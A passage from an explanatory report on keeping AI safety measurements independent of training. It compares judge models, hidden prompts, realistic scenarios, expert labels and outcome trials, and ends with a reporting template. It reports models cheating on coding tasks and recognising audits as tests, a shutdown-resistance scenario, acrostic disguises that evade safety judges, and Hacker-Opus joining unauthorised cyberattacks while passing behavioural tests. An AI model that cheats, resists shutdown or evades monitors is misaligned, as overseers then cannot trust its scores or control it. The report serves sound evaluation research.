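Anthropic's main defense is to keep three sets of situations apart. Its audits and its monitoring of training and real use form an outer layer that it doesn't train against or consult while developing a fix. When the outer layer reveals a problem, researchers write a simple test that reproduces it and try fixes on that test. The training data for the fix come from a third set of situations. Anthropic acknowledges that the outer layer still influences training indirectly, because it determines which problems get fixed. The separation also depends on software to enforce it, and that software failed to do so for the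 reasoning text.

### What the available measures cost and miss

No available measure is at once cheap, accurate and independent of training. The ratings below are rough because they depend on the product and the harm.

| Measure | Cost | Main errors | What it may share with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another judge | Low | Misreads unfamiliar or disguised answers | Training labels, base model, definition of harm |
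| Expert labels | High for each answer | Experts disagree, and small samples miss rare harm | Written guidelines, sometimes the same people |
| Newly written scenarios | Moderate | Artificial details and narrow coverage | The model that writes or grades them |
| Hidden prompts | Moderate, with regular replacement | Prompts may differ from real use | Judge, categories of harm |
| Real outcomes | Highest, and slow | Rare events with many other causes | Usually very little |

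Researchers usually try another judge first because it can grade thousands of answers quickly. Yang and colleagues compared seven safety judges and found none that both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. All seven caught fewer of the unsafe answers when a request used either of two acrostic disguises, so switching judges would not have solved the problem. These results also depend partly on automated grading, because other models supplied the reference labels and three experts checked only samples of them.

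Hidden prompts keep developers from training on a test, but they don't make its scoring independent. MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, keeps the official prompts of its AILuminate safety benchmark secret, but language models score the answers, and they may have the same blind spots as the judge that a developer used in training. Suppose a judge flags 1 percent of a model's answers to familiar prompts and 2 percent of its answers to hidden ones, while experts find 6 percent of the hidden-prompt answers harmful. The judge's result on familiar prompts is five percentage points below the experts' figure. Switching to hidden prompts closes one point of that gap, and the other four remain because the judge misses harmful answers.

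New scenarios can test behavior that single prompts can't, but models often recognize them as tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. The judge mistook the test for real use in 4.6 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Giving the model that builds the tests real instructions, tools and code raised the rate to 32.8 percent. The more realistic tests didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, which is mildly reassuring about the older tests.

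Sonnet 4.5 also built the scenarios, judged their realism and decided whether the model had cheated, so the study had little independence from the model it tested. Real materials also help less when the scenario itself is suspicious. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the judge almost never mistook the test for real use, even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate of such mistakes to 15 percent, and adding real materials then raised it to 19 percent.

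Commentators have raised the same concern about Anthropic's released models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) objects that Claude Mythos 5 both conducts and grades the conversations in the company's automated audit. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that agreement among evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions.

A test can also be independent of training and still fail to detect the harm. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic researchers trained to cheat. It took part in unauthorized cyberattacks in all of the researchers' simulations of recent incidents, while a version not trained to cheat never did. Yet the usual behavioral tests showed very little sign of a problem. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Hacker-Opus's overall score on Anthropic's automated assessment even improved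 slightly. Before relying on a new test, developers can check for this weakness by running the test on a model known to misbehave.

Expert labels avoid many of the errors that automated judges share, but they are slow to collect, and measuring a low rate of harm takes many of them. At five minutes an answer, an expert needs about 170 hours to label 2,000 answers. If experts find no harmful answers among 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 answers with none found harmful. An automated judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no statistical correction can cut that number by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

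If a study measures real outcomes, no judge has to guess what would happen if someone followed a model's written advice. Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

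Even a trial of this kind leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 5 percent of unaided novices could complete a task, a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss a tripling of that rate about half the time. The models tested were also more than six months old when the results appeared. For most products, outcome trials are therefore better as an occasional check on cheaper measures than as a test of every release.

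### A reporting template

A safety report can let readers judge how independent a test is from training. For each test, it should include the signal the system was trained against, what the test shares with that signal, the system's scores on both and the gap between them, and the number of decisions the test influenced.

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. A developer has trained a chatbot to satisfy judge A. An outside group writes 2,000 new prompts, and judge A flags 20 of the chatbot's answers as harmful. Experts who don't see those verdicts label 80 answers harmful. They agree with judge A on 12, so 68 answers are harmful only according to the experts and 8 only according to judge A. With b for the first of these numbers, c for the second and n for the number of answers, the gap and its standard error are:

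gap = (b − c) / n = (68 − 8) / 2,000 = 3.0 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 0.43 percentage points

The 95 percent interval is the gap plus or minus about twice the standard error, or 2.2 to 3.8 points. Scoring the same answers both ways prevents differences between prompt sets from distorting the comparison. The developer also uses a second judge, B, and tries the chatbot with a small group of users.

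| | Judge B | Experts | Trial with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-against signal | Judge A | Judge A | Judge A |
| What the test shares with it | Base model and safety guidelines | Safety guidelines | Nothing known |
| Judge A's score | 1.0% harmful | 1.0% harmful | 0.8% of conversations flagged |
| The test's score | 2.5% harmful | 4.0% harmful | 3 confirmed injuries in 10,000 conversations |
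| Gap, with 95% interval | 1.5 points (0.8 to 2.2) | 3.0 points (2.2 to 3.8) | Not calculated, because the units differ |
| Decisions the test influenced | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Judge B detects only half the gap that the experts find. It shares a base model with judge A, and the developer used it 12 times to choose among versions of the chatbot, so its 2.5 percent may well be too low. It is no longer a held-out measure by the strict definition. The count of decisions should include every model the developer rejected because of the test, since those failures affect how much evidence a later pass provides.

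The intervals account only for chance variation in which prompts the outside group wrote. Experts may disagree about what counts as harmful, so the report should also give the harm rate when one expert's objection is enough to count a response as harmful and the rate when all the experts must agree. The three injuries are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.6 to 9 per 10,000 conversations. Some users may also not have reported their injuries.

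If the developer retrains the chatbot because of the experts' 4 percent figure, the zero in the experts' column changes to a one, and the next version needs to be tested with new prompts.
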